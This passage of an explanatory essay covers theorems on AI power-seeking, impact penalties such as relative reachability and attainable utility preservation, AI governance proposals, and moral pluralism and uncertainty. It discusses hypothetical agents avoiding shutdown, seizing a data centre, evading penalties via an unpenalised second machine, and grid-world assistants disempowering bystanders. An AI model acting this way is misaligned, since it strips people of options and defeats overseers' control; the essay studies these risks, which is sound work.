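| Carry on | 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.75 |
| Take the data centre | 9 | 3.17 bits | 0.90 |

An agent with random rewards is equally likely to prefer any of the ten end states. It prefers shutdown 10% of the time, can get what it wants with its present computers 30% of the time, and needs the data centre 60% of the time.

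Turner and colleagues proved a more general result. If one state offers all the options of another, or a relabelled copy of them, it has at least as much power for "most" rewards. Here "most" means that, across every possible way of swapping the rewards between states, at least as many of the resulting assignments favour the first state as the second. They concluded that agents would tend to avoid shutdown, because it usually leads to a single state that the agent can never leave. They also conjectured that agents who care enough about the future would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

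*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) reaches a similar result with fewer assumptions about goals and environments. Tarsney represents an agent's power by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one choice gives the agent everything in the other choice's set and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If that choice expands the set in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. More money, energy or computing power could have roughly this effect, because they help with almost any goal. Survival also counts as power, since an agent that survives can usually still do nothing.

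But most real choices involve trade-offs. A system that could take control of either a shipping company or a chemical plant would gain different options from each, and nobody could predict its choice without knowing more about its goals. Tarsney therefore thinks power may often be a poor guide to what an agent will do. He thinks it is a better guide for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and these are the ones that could cause an existential catastrophe.

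### Do these results show that AGI would disempower humanity?

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but he argues that the case for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

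He raises three challenges to Turner and colleagues' argument. One is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as seeking control over humanity. Their theorems concern an agent's ability to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and an agent could equally use that ability to save whales. Disempowering humanity might even reduce the agent's options, since it would have fewer other agents to interact with.

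Thorstad's next challenge replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. In each, the agent might count sheep in a slightly different way. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most rewards favour going there, so designers could make agents safe by giving them this choice. If a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much the same, then counting states is not a good way to predict its behaviour.

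His remaining challenge is that swapping an agent's rewards reveals little about the rewards it actually has. A man who helps an old woman across the street could also have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Most ways of swapping his values between these outcomes would make him a criminal, but that doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out decent. Similarly, training may make some goals far more likely than others.

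This is a strong objection to predicting how trained systems will behave by counting possible goals, but it doesn't show that training will produce good goals. Thorstad's evidence on that point includes a conversation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do with real power.

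Thorstad's objection is also much weaker against an agent that people deliberately build to maximise its own options. The designers chose its goal, so nobody has to guess it by swapping rewards. In the graph above, an agent with random rewards needs the data centre only 60% of the time, but an option-maximising agent always takes it.

Dreamland adds another problem for Nero's metric. An AGI that counted every distinct state could increase its score by running endless trivial variations on a computer. It would be harmless but useless if it stopped there, though it would need more computers if it wanted more variations.

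### Leaving other people's options alone

An AI system could instead aim to avoid harming existing options. This is more modest than maximising its own options, and taking a data centre from its owners would normally violate it. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure such harm, mostly as a penalty subtracted from the system's reward.

One of these is relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues described in a 2019 paper. It compares the states that can be reached after the agent acts with those that could have been reached if it had done nothing. If an action makes six of ten equally important states unreachable, the average loss is 0.6, and the designers multiply this by a weight to get the penalty. In an early test in a grid world, a simple environment made of squares, the penalty led an agent to take a longer route instead of pushing a box into a corner where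 it would be stuck.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues published in 2020, measures the change in the agent's own ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals:

Penalty = average of |ability after the action − ability after doing nothing|

Suppose an agent could achieve three auxiliary goals to degrees of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 if it did nothing, and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 if it took over the data centre. The changes are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, so the penalty for the takeover is their average, 0.3. Gains count as well as losses, which discourages the agent from collecting power it doesn't need. In small grid worlds, the penalty made agents more cautious even with randomly chosen auxiliary goals.

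The archiving AGI does not clearly score badly on either measure. If it could still bring about all ten states, including those with living people, relative reachability would record no loss. Yang and colleagues identify the underlying difficulty, which is that a state may remain accessible only because somebody else controls the way to it. Attainable utility preservation would probably penalise the takeover for giving the AGI so much power, but only indirectly, since the formula contains nothing about what people can do.

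Both measures also compare an action with doing nothing, so an agent that is cautious in this sense has no reason to stop a pandemic that would happen if it did nothing. It may avoid curing a disease if the cure would change too much. It might also evade the penalty by building a second machine that has no such penalty.

Yang and colleagues offer a more recent alternative that measures people's control directly. They compare a bystander's empowerment under a trained AI assistant with that under a reference assistant, which acts at random in their experiments. If the bystander has less empowerment under the trained assistant, that assistant has disempowered them. The archiving AGI clearly fails this test because dead people can't influence anything.

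They tested assistants in 5 × 5 grids containing walls and boxes, where a simulated user and a simulated bystander each tried to reach their own goals. Some assistants maximised the user's empowerment, while others inferred the user's goal and helped with that. No assistant had any reason to harm the bystander. The table shows how often it happened anyway, in 100 random layouts for each level of ability:

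| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant with more abilities did not always do more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that inferred the user's goal used its power to freeze people because it treated the bystander as interference. An assistant that maximised empowerment had less reason to do this because it already expected the bystander to move at random.

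In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learned to leave the box there because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user. This counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes move the box by accident. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the trained one didn't reduce the bystander's options. So whether failing to help someone counts as reducing their options depends on the baseline the researchers choose.

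These artificial worlds are tiny, and the simulated people do not learn to respond to the assistant. But they show that giving options to one person can take them from another, even when the assistant has no goals of its own. In a preliminary test on 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, Yang and colleagues had an assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment instead. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved significantly less. The objective weighted the two people equally, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise.

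### A policy of keeping governments' options open

In Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, the options belong to democratic governments. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid strict rules on AI for now, while preparing to regulate well if this becomes necessary. They make four assumptions:

- AI could bring about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within the next ten years.
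- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what its risks and benefits will be, or how best to manage them.
- Any technology with such great civilian and military uses will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity to provide it.

The measures they propose would mostly give governments better information and more expertise. Companies would report safety tests to the government and publish information that is less sensitive, and independent auditors would check what the companies did. The burden could be light, since Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned US reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also want legal protection for employees who report serious dangers, even when no law has been broken, and better pay and faster hiring for government experts.

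Other measures would stop governments from losing options. If another country steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the model's home government can no longer control who uses it. Rigid definitions can also become useless. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Months after legislators passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the threshold much faster than a legislature. For similar reasons, Winter and Bullock oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws before Congress has decided what should replace them.

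They respond to several objections:

- Officials with more capacity to regulate may regulate too much. Winter and Bullock accept this risk, but prefer oversight by elected politicians to keeping regulators weak.
- Agencies that can change rules quickly may escape democratic control. Winter and Bullock reply that an unprepared government is more likely to take drastic and undemocratic action in an emergency.
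- Governments may use their new powers to entrench themselves. For this reason, Winter and Bullock do not propose wider emergency powers, and they suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.
- Private bodies could do the regulating. Winter and Bullock think these can help, but somebody still has to license them and enforce the rules against companies that refuse to cooperate.

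Many of these measures are attractive when probabilities are unknown because they are cheap and would be useful in very different futures. Winter and Bullock would also set almost no limit on the money and political effort that governments devote to them, but their argument for this is weaker. They reason that even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the commitment. A small improvement might not, and the same money and experts could also reduce the risk of pandemics or nuclear war.

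Waiting to regulate can also close off options. Winter and Bullock worry that governments will adopt bad rules and find them hard to remove, but while governments wait, a company could do something equally hard to undo, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. They agree that governments may have to act if severe risks appear. Their plan therefore works only if the warning comes early enough, because even a well-prepared regulator will have no options left if the first clear sign of misaligned AGI is that it has already taken control.

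LawAI, which published the essay, describes it in the announcement *Radical Optionality* using the phrase "preserve" optionality, but the essay uses "maximize". The difference matters because training experts and creating new legal powers gives governments options they didn't have before. Some of these options may come at the expense of companies or citizens.

### Whose options count?

Winter and Bullock discuss a case in which such interests conflict. In a contract dispute, the US Department of War took or threatened action against the AI company Anthropic, including shutting it out of defence supply chains. Winter and Bullock think the government appears to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies, but they also think a government might need to take this kind of action in a real emergency. Keeping that option open for the government makes the company less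 free to refuse its demands.

Counting options equally would not resolve such conflicts. Closing a terrorist's laboratory takes away the terrorist's option of releasing a deadly virus. Almost everyone would approve, because releasing it would kill millions of people and end all their options. But some cases are less clear. An AI system that prevented anyone from building a rival system might protect humanity from misaligned AGI while making its own control permanent. Whether it preserved more options than it destroyed would depend on how likely the rival was to cause a catastrophe and how much people valued governing themselves.

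Future people are especially easy to leave out because a measure of present empowerment gives no weight to people who take no actions today. An AGI could leave everyone now alive with plenty of choices while using up resources that later generations would need. To include those generations, somebody would have to estimate what they will be able to do and decide how much their options should count relative to those of people alive now.

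Somebody also has to set these weights. Designers could set them, but a few engineers would then decide how much influence everyone else should have. An elected government would have a better claim, though it represents only its own citizens and not future generations. If the AGI set the weights itself, people would already have lost one of their most important choices.

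## Why do pluralists think one value is not enough?

Pluralists think people have reason to care about several different things, and that no single value can account for all of them. A funder who follows maxipok, for example, has no way to tell whether extinction is worse than permanent tyranny. A funder who values only information has trouble explaining why an AGI should not archive humanity and then let it die out.

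The opposite view, monism, is that only one value is fundamental. The philosopher Christian Blum notes that monism was dominant for most of the history of philosophy but has only a few defenders today.

### Ross's five duties

One of the most influential pluralists was the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains, he recognised five basic duties:

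- Fidelity: keep your promises.
- Reparation: put right the wrongs you have done.
- Gratitude: return the services other people have done you.
- Beneficence: bring about as much good as you can.
- Non-maleficence: do not harm others.

None of these duties is absolute. Each counts for or against an action, and a person has to weigh them to decide what she should do. For example, she may lie to a would-be murderer to save a friend, although Ross thought lying normally wrongs the listener and breaks an implicit promise to speak honestly. He did not think any single principle explains all five duties.

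Ross mainly argued against utilitarians who held that the right action is always one that produces the most good. He objected that someone deciding whether to keep a promise thinks much more about having made it than about the consequences of keeping it. He also complained that utilitarians treat other people only as possible beneficiaries, when those people may also be one's creditors, parents or friends.

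Ross's theory can change how a government ranks threats. Suppose an asteroid and the government's own weapons laboratory each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction, and removing either risk would cost the same. Maxipok gives no reason to prefer either project. But Ross thought the duty not to harm people was weightier than the duty to benefit them, which suggests that the government should deal with the laboratory first. A private foundation that created neither risk would not have this reason to start with the laboratory.

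Pluralists also appeal to regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) describes an argument by Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker that someone can make the right choice and still reasonably regret what she gave up. This would be strange if her options differed only in how much of one value they contained, since nobody regrets taking ten coins instead of five. Thomas Hurka replies with a case where someone can give five units of pleasure to one person or ten to another. A monist would give the ten, but could still regret that the first person got nothing. Stocker would probably answer that this isn't a moral loss for a monist, who cares only about the total. The argument from regret is therefore suggestive but inconclusive.

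Someone can value many things without being a pluralist at the most basic level. A utilitarian, for example, can value friendship, knowledge and political freedom because they all make people happier. Ross made the stronger claim that nothing deeper explains the items on his list.

### Goods without a common measure

The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy often have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026), a preprint on AI alignment, interprets him as meaning that there are no right weights for these values, rather than that people have yet to discover them.

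Someone who doesn't know which of two sealed jars holds more coins could find out by opening them and counting. But if Berlin is right, she could never find out how much equality is worth a given amount of liberty, however much more she learned.

Ruth Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. Two things are incommensurable if no single unit can measure the value of both. They are incomparable if no positive relation of value holds between them, such as one being better or both being equally good. Incommensurable things can still be comparable. A donation to Oxfam could be morally better than a new car even if no unit measures the value of both. Chang adds that any comparison has to be in some respect. Justice might be better than mercy for keeping a state secure, for example, but worse for being godly.

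The best-known argument that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another uses a choice of career. Joseph Raz imagined someone who could succeed as a lawyer or a clarinettist, where neither career seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slight improvement to the legal career, such as a small pay rise, would make it the better choice, but it doesn't seem to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports two other explanations. One career may be better although she can't tell which, so a small pay rise would not remove her doubt. Or "better" may be a vague word like "bald", so in borderline cases it is neither true nor false that one career is better. Raz's example is good evidence against exact equality, but it does not prove that the careers lack a common measure. The difference matters in practice because a funder who is merely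 ignorant can look for more evidence, but if her values have no common measure, even complete evidence will not settle her choice.

Chang thinks options like these may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and they worked in such different fields that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad sculptor. We can imagine a series of sculptors from the bad one up to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last. Chang argues that one small improvement could not suddenly make comparison with Mozart impossible, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too.

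The lack of a common unit causes the most trouble when probabilities are involved. Suppose a funder is sure that extinction is worse than permanent tyranny. One project would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and another would lower the chance of tyranny by 0.3 points. To choose by expected value, she has to know whether extinction is more than three times as bad as tyranny, and she can't work that out from her ranking alone. Chang concludes that where values are incommensurable, expected utility theory is at best a crude guide.

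### Ord's five grounds for reducing existential risk

In *The Precipice*, Ord offers five different moral grounds for reducing existential risk, which an entry on the EA Forum also lists:

- **The present:** a catastrophe could kill everyone now alive or ruin their lives.
- **The future:** it could prevent or spoil the lives of all later generations.
- **The past:** people today inherited knowledge, institutions and unfinished projects, and would fail to pass them on.
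- **Civilisational virtue:** humanity would show a lack of prudence and patience if it gambled with its own survival, much as a reckless person does.
- **Cosmic significance:** humans may be the only beings in the universe who can act for moral reasons.

A utilitarian can accept the first two without becoming a pluralist, because both can be based on wellbeing. The appeal to the past is harder to base on wellbeing, since our ancestors gain nothing from what we do now. It is closer to Ross's duty of gratitude.

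All five grounds count against a sudden extinction caused by humanity's own carelessness, but their implications differ for other catastrophes. The table shows what each ground implies for four cases.

| Ground | Sudden extinction | Replacement by AI successors | Permanent tyranny | A future of great suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The present** | Everyone alive dies. | The loss depends on whether people die early or live out their lives. | People lose their freedom but may keep their lives. | There is little loss if the suffering begins after they are dead. |
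| **The future** | There are no later generations. | The loss depends on whether the successors have good lives. | Later generations exist but have worse lives. | This may be worse than having no later generations. |
| **The past** | Inherited projects end. | The successors might continue them. | Science may go on, but the long effort to win freedom fails. | People endure conditions that their ancestors worked to end. |
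| **Civilisational virtue** | This is a grave failure if humanity was reckless, but not if nobody could have foreseen the danger. | The failure is smaller if people chose this carefully. | People failed to protect their freedom. | People were cruel or indifferent. |
| **Cosmic significance** | The universe may lose its only moral agents. | There is no loss if the successors can act morally. | Moral agents survive, but few can act freely. | Moral agents may survive, but they do or allow great harm. |

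Someone who cares only about the present would probably rank sudden extinction as the worst of the four and a distant future of suffering as the least bad, while someone who cares only about the future could reverse that order. The first person has more reason to fund work on pandemics and nuclear war, which could kill people soon. The second may also want to fund research on the treatment of digital minds, even if none will exist for decades.

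Replacement by AI is the hardest case to classify because much depends on what the successors are like. If they have no experiences, they add no wellbeing to the future. If they have rich and happy lives, someone who cares only about future wellbeing might welcome them, but someone concerned with the present would still object if they killed the people now alive.

### Three views of extinction by a superintelligence

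In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) shows how people can condemn the same event for different reasons. In the main example, an AI system far more capable than humans pursues its own goals and kills everyone within a week. Torres doubts this will happen but uses it to compare moral views.

Almost everyone agrees that the event would be bad because people would suffer and die early. To show where they disagree, Torres separates the process of going extinct from the later state of being extinct:

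- On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the process is bad. Torres holds a qualified version of this view.
- On further-loss views, it is also bad that humanity no longer exists, because this means the loss of future happiness, art, science or unfinished projects.
- On pro-extinctionist views, it is better for humanity to be extinct than to go on existing, for instance because life contains so much suffering or because people destroy the natural world.

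The differences are clearer when the superintelligence causes extinction in other ways. It might kill everyone instantly and painlessly, without warning. Or it might use good philosophical arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over about 120 years.

| | Violent attack | Instant, painless death | Everyone freely stops having children |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equivalence** | Very bad | Very bad if death harms the person who dies, otherwise perhaps not bad | Not bad |
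| **Further-loss** | Very bad, mostly because of what is lost afterwards | Very bad for the same reason | Still very bad |
| **Pro-extinctionist** | A very bad process, followed by a better state | Usually a bad process, because it cuts lives short, followed by a better state | Good |

Derek Parfit, who held a further-loss view, argued that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%. With eight billion people alive, the last 1% is 80 million deaths. On an equivalence view, these deaths are terrible in the same way as the others, but for Parfit they would also prevent everything humanity could have gone on to achieve. If the future population could be as large as Bostrom estimates, that loss would be far greater than the loss of eight billion lives.

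Equivalence views still give people strong reasons to prevent a violent extinction. Torres argues that people struggle to grasp the scale of eight billion deaths, and that going extinct could bring a kind of despair that other disasters do not. People often comfort one another by saying that something is not the end of the world, but they could not truthfully say this during an extinction.

A funder's choice can depend on her view of extinction. Suppose one project would certainly save 100 million people from a famine, and another would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Counting only people alive now, the second prevents 80 million deaths in expectation. On an equivalence view, the first is better unless the extinction would involve much more suffering. On most further-loss views, the second is better. Most pro-extinctionists would save people from the famine and would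 also oppose a violent extinction, but they wouldn't count the loss of later generations against it.

Torres also points out that the word "human" can hide a disagreement. Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include a superintelligence. Greaves and MacAskill count descendants of comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. Under definitions like these, an AI system could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction. Two people could therefore both promise to prevent human extinction even if one of them was trying to replace our species.

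### The call for pluralism in existential risk studies

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the field has relied too much on one set of values. They object that the most influential approach, which they call "techno-utopian", combines the study of how humanity might go extinct with a moral view about why that matters, and that most people do not share this view. They want researchers to study the two questions separately and bring in more kinds of people and methods, and they want the public to have a greater say over policy. They also warn that believing the stakes are enormous can lead people to support dangerous measures. In 2023, Gideon Futerman and other researchers published a *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, which also called for a wider range of methods and perspectives.

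These proposals do not depend on Ross or Berlin being right. A utilitarian could agree that researchers with similar backgrounds will overlook some risks, and that people exposed to a danger should have a say in managing it. Someone who accepts all five of Ross's duties could still think that governments should leave these decisions to experts.

One answer to the critics is that the case for reducing existential risk does not need an unusual moral view. Carl Shulman argued in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending much more on this for the sake of people alive today. For example, if a country of 330 million people values preventing one death at $10 million, lowering the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would prevent 33,000 deaths there in expectation, a benefit worth $330 billion. This answers the complaint about unrepresentative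 values well if the estimate of the reduction is credible, but it does not address who should make that estimate or decide which risks to accept.

Another answer comes from within the movement. In *Existential Advocacy*, Bliss's empirical study of lawyers and other advocates who work on existential risk, one interviewee called theirs in some ways "the most inclusive movement, because it's trying to preserve everything". Critics reply that the movement draws attention away from present injustices. Another interviewee described lawmakers asking how they could think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". An official who wants to preserve everything may still have to decide whether to spend this year's money on pandemic shelters or on people without homes.

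### Can a pluralist rank anything?

Monists can object that a list of values without weights gives a funder no ranking. Suppose she scores three projects from 0 to 10 on how much each would protect present lives, future generations and political freedom:

- Project A scores 6, 4 and 2.
- Project B scores 3, 5 and 5.
- Project C scores 2, 4 and 2.

She can reject C, because A is at least as good on every value and better on one. But she can't choose between A and B without comparing the values. B wins by 13 to 12 if all three count equally, but A wins by 18 to 16 if present lives count double. Spizzirri makes a similar point about AI systems with several objectives. Designers can keep every option that no other option beats on all counts, but when the system acts, it has to choose one. That requires an implicit weighting, an arbitrary pick or a human decision.

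The objection is partly right, but pluralists can still make rough comparisons between values. Ross gave his duties rough weights, and thought that harming someone is wrong unless the benefit is far larger than the harm. Chang argues that a very important instance of one value can be better than a trivial instance of another, even if nobody can rank the two values in general. A pluralist can therefore judge that killing everyone is worse than making air travellers queue for an extra hour, without knowing how many hours of liberty a life is worth. These comparisons are least useful when the options are close, and those are often the choices a funder most wants help with.

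A pluralist may also make a series of permissible choices that leaves her worse off. Suppose neither an AI project nor a nuclear project is better than the other, even if either is made slightly worse. A funder could move her money from the AI project to a slightly worse version of the nuclear project, and then to a worse version of the AI project she started with. *Incommensurable Values* reports one reply to the similar case of careers, which is that whatever makes the options worth choosing also counts against constantly switching between them. That is sensible advice for a foundation, since half-finished projects rarely achieve much.

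Monists also need weights unless people agree on how to measure their single value. A funder who cared only about information still had to decide how much genomes matter compared with living languages.

### Do all the values depend on survival?

The other strong reply from monists is that the values on any plausible list all depend on people being alive. Dead people can't enjoy liberty, do justice, keep promises or learn anything. A pluralist should therefore want humanity to survive whatever weights she chooses, and a monist may conclude that survival alone is enough to set priorities.

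A simple formula shows how far this reply goes. Suppose a pluralist cares about liberty and happiness, and counts extinction as zero:

Value = *s* × [*wL* + (1 − *w*)*H*]

- *s* is the probability that humanity survives.
- *L* and *H* are how much liberty and happiness people will have if it does, each on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *w* is the weight she gives to liberty, between 0 and 1.

If *L* and *H* are positive and fixed, a higher *s* increases the total for every possible *w*, so people with very different values can all support asteroid defence.

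But suppose that a programme of mass surveillance would stop some engineered pandemics. It would raise the chance of survival from 90% to 92%, lower liberty from 0.8 to 0.7 and leave happiness at 0.8. Without the programme, the total is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 whatever the weights. With it, the result depends on *w*:

- If liberty has a weight of 10%, the total is 0.92 × (0.07 + 0.72) ≈ 0.727, so the programme is worthwhile.
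- If liberty has a weight of 50%, the total is 0.92 × (0.35 + 0.40) = 0.69, so it is not.

The two choices are equal when liberty has a weight of about 17%. Everyone in this example agrees that liberty and happiness require survival, but they can still disagree about whether to accept the programme. If Berlin is right that no correct weight exists, the formula can show only which weights favour which choice.

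Some values do not depend on human survival. A world without people contains no human suffering, and many other species would do better in it. If *H* could fall far enough below zero, as it might in a future of great suffering, a higher chance of survival would make the total worse. The claim that every value depends on survival therefore leaves out pro-extinctionists' reasons and assumes that the future will be good on balance.

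People also disagree about who has to survive. Someone who cares about cosmic significance needs only some beings who can act morally, and AI successors might qualify. A parent who cares about her own children needs those children to live. Both would want to prevent a catastrophe that left nothing behind, but if AI successors replaced humanity, only the parent would think the precondition for what she values had failed.

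Most choices about existential risk also involve partial losses. One project might lower the chance of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity, and another might lower the chance of a permanent tyranny that kills hardly anyone. Humanity could survive either disaster, so knowing that peace and freedom both require living people isn't enough for a funder to choose between the projects.

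## How can several values be combined into one decision?

A pluralist thinks that present lives, future generations and knowledge all matter, and no discovery would let her drop one of them. Someone else may think that a single moral view is correct without knowing which. This is moral uncertainty, as distinct from uncertainty about facts. Such a person has some credence in each view, and would follow only the correct one if she learned which it was.

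The difference affects which methods each can use. A pluralist can't just act on her most credible value, because she accepts all of them. If she thinks her values have a common measure, she can weight them and add them up, as in the surveillance example. If she agrees with Berlin that they have none, she can still divide her budget among them or look for a project that serves all of them fairly well. A morally uncertain person can use any of these methods, with credences in place of weights, and can also follow the view she finds most credible. One of her views may be pluralist, like Ross's.

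### Following one view, or averaging them all

Suppose a funder has a credence of 0.5 in a moral view that gives most weight to the long-run future, 0.3 in one that gives most weight to people alive now, and 0.2 in one that gives most weight to knowledge. She can spend her budget on AGI safety, biosecurity or knowledge archives. The table gives invented scores for how much good the whole budget would do if spent on each option, under each view. For simplicity, half the money does half as much good.

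| Project | Future view (0.5) | Present view (0.3) | Knowledge view (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI safety** | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| **Biosecurity** | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| **Knowledge archives** | 10 | 2 | 60 |

The simplest method is to act on the view with the highest credence. The funder then gives everything to AGI safety and never has to compare scores across views.

The main objection is that the answer depends on how the funder counts views. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. If she splits the 90% evenly between ten slightly different versions of utilitarianism, each has only 9%, so she has to follow egoism. In the funder's case, dividing the future view into two versions with 0.25 each would make the present view her favourite and send all the money to biosecurity.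 Defenders of the method have proposed a test for when two theories count as the same, but Newberry and Ord think the test has problems.

The funder could avoid this difficulty by adding up her credence in all the views that recommend each option, then choosing the option most likely to be right. But this method still ignores how much is at stake. If she had 51% credence that one project was slightly better and 49% credence that it was a disaster, she would have to choose it.

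Maximising expected choiceworthiness takes the stakes into account. It treats moral uncertainty in the same way that expected value treats uncertainty about facts:

EC(*a*) = Σ p_i × u_i(*a*)

- *a* is the option.
- p_i is the person's credence in view *i*.
- u_i(*a*) is how good the option is according to that view, which philosophers call its choiceworthiness.

For the three projects, the totals are:

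- AGI safety: 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 58
- Biosecurity: 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 33
- Knowledge archives: 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 60 = 17.6

AGI safety wins again, and it would still win if the funder split the future view into several versions. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend this method in their book *Moral Uncertainty*.

One objection is that a view with very little credence can determine the decision if its scores are large enough. If the funder had 1% credence in a view that gave some other project a score of 10,000, that view alone would add 100 to the project's total, more than AGI safety's 58. Defenders can reply that sensitivity to stakes is the reason for using the method, and that it is hard to say how much is too much. The other objection is that the calculation adds scores from different views as if they were in the same unit.

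### Comparing value across theories

Suppose the funder divides every score on the future view by ten, so that AGI safety scores 10, biosecurity 4 and archives 1. The projects keep the same order on that view, and replacing archives with AGI safety would still do three times as much good as replacing them with biosecurity. But the expected totals become 13 for AGI safety, 15 for biosecurity and 13.1 for archives, so biosecurity comes first.

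The funder therefore needs to know how many points on the present view equal one point on the future view, and neither view contains this information. Combining the views without it is like adding dollars to yen without an exchange rate. Newberry and Ord give the example of a rule that absolutely forbids eating pork. A utilitarian can say how much eating a pork pie reduces welfare, but it is unclear how that loss compares with breaking the rule.

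Some comparisons look easier, such as one between two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals count. They could use the value of a human life as their common unit. But someone who thinks human suffering is bad in a distinctive way may not agree that both utilitarians value human lives as she does, even if they assign the same number to a human life.

Another solution is to normalise the scores, which means rescaling them so that each view has an equal say before credences come in. There are two common ways to do this:

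- **Range:** set each view's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1. On the future view, biosecurity is a third of the way from 10 to 100, so it gets 0.33.
- **Variance:** subtract the view's average score from each of its scores and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from the average. Every view then has a variance of 1.

| Project | Original scores | Future view divided by ten | Range | Variance |
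|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI safety** | 58 | 13 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| **Biosecurity** | 33 | 15 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| **Knowledge archives** | 17.6 | 13.1 | 0.20 | −0.65 |

The range and variance totals are the same whether or not the funder divides the future view's scores by ten. The range method sets the scale using only a view's highest and lowest scores, while the variance method uses all of them. Newberry and Ord report that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues found in a 2020 study that variance was the more promising basis.

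Normalising can make a decision depend on projects that nobody would fund. Suppose the funder also receives an application for a reckless AGI project that scores −200 on the future view, 2 on the present view and 10 on the knowledge view. Biosecurity scores higher than this project on all three views. But including the project widens the future view's range from 90 points to 300, so the normalised gap between AGI safety and biosecurity on that view falls from 0.67 to 0.20. Biosecurity now wins by 0.74 to 0.69, and it also wins under the variance method.

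In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) discuss a similar case in which the hopeless application is to inject rats with one random chemical after another. They suggest measuring the spread only among options that no other option beats on every view. The funder would then ignore the reckless project and return to AGI safety.

A deeper problem is that giving every view an equal say assumes the decision matters equally on every view. If little was at stake in this choice on the future view, normalising would hide that. The funder can't check this from the original scores, because scores a tenth as large could reflect lower stakes or just a different unit.

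### A parliament of moral views

Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a morally uncertain person should imagine a parliament, and he developed the idea with Ord. Each view has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. With 100 seats, the future view would have 50 delegates, the present view 30 and the knowledge view 20. The delegates negotiate and vote, and she does what they decide.

Newberry and Ord tentatively favour proportional chances voting. The delegates can first trade votes, propose new options and make deals. Each then casts one vote, and a lottery picks the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Without deals, AGI safety would have a 50% chance of winning, biosecurity 30% and archives 20%.

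Under ordinary majority voting, a group with 51 delegates could ignore everyone else. The lottery gives smaller groups something to bargain with. In this example, it has an expected score of 64 on the future view, 19.4 on the present view and 23 on the knowledge view. Suppose a delegate proposes a pandemic shelter that would also house an archive, and this option scores 70, 25 and 25 on the same views. Each score is higher than the lottery's, so delegates who could make a binding deal would all vote for it.

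An obvious objection is that a parliament can reach almost any decision, depending on its rules. Newberry and Ord accept that the idea covers a family of methods, and every voting system has serious defects. Many funders would also be uneasy about letting a lottery decide where their money goes. Delegates can avoid the lottery by agreeing on a compromise, but only if there is one they all prefer. No single project of the original three, and no split of the budget among them, is at least as good as the lottery on every view and better on at least one.

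### What would the views agree to?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the voting with a formula from bargaining theory, the study of how people divide the gains from cooperation. They treat each moral view as a party to a negotiation and look for the option with the largest Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash:

Nash product = Π (u_i(*a*) − d_i)^(p_i)

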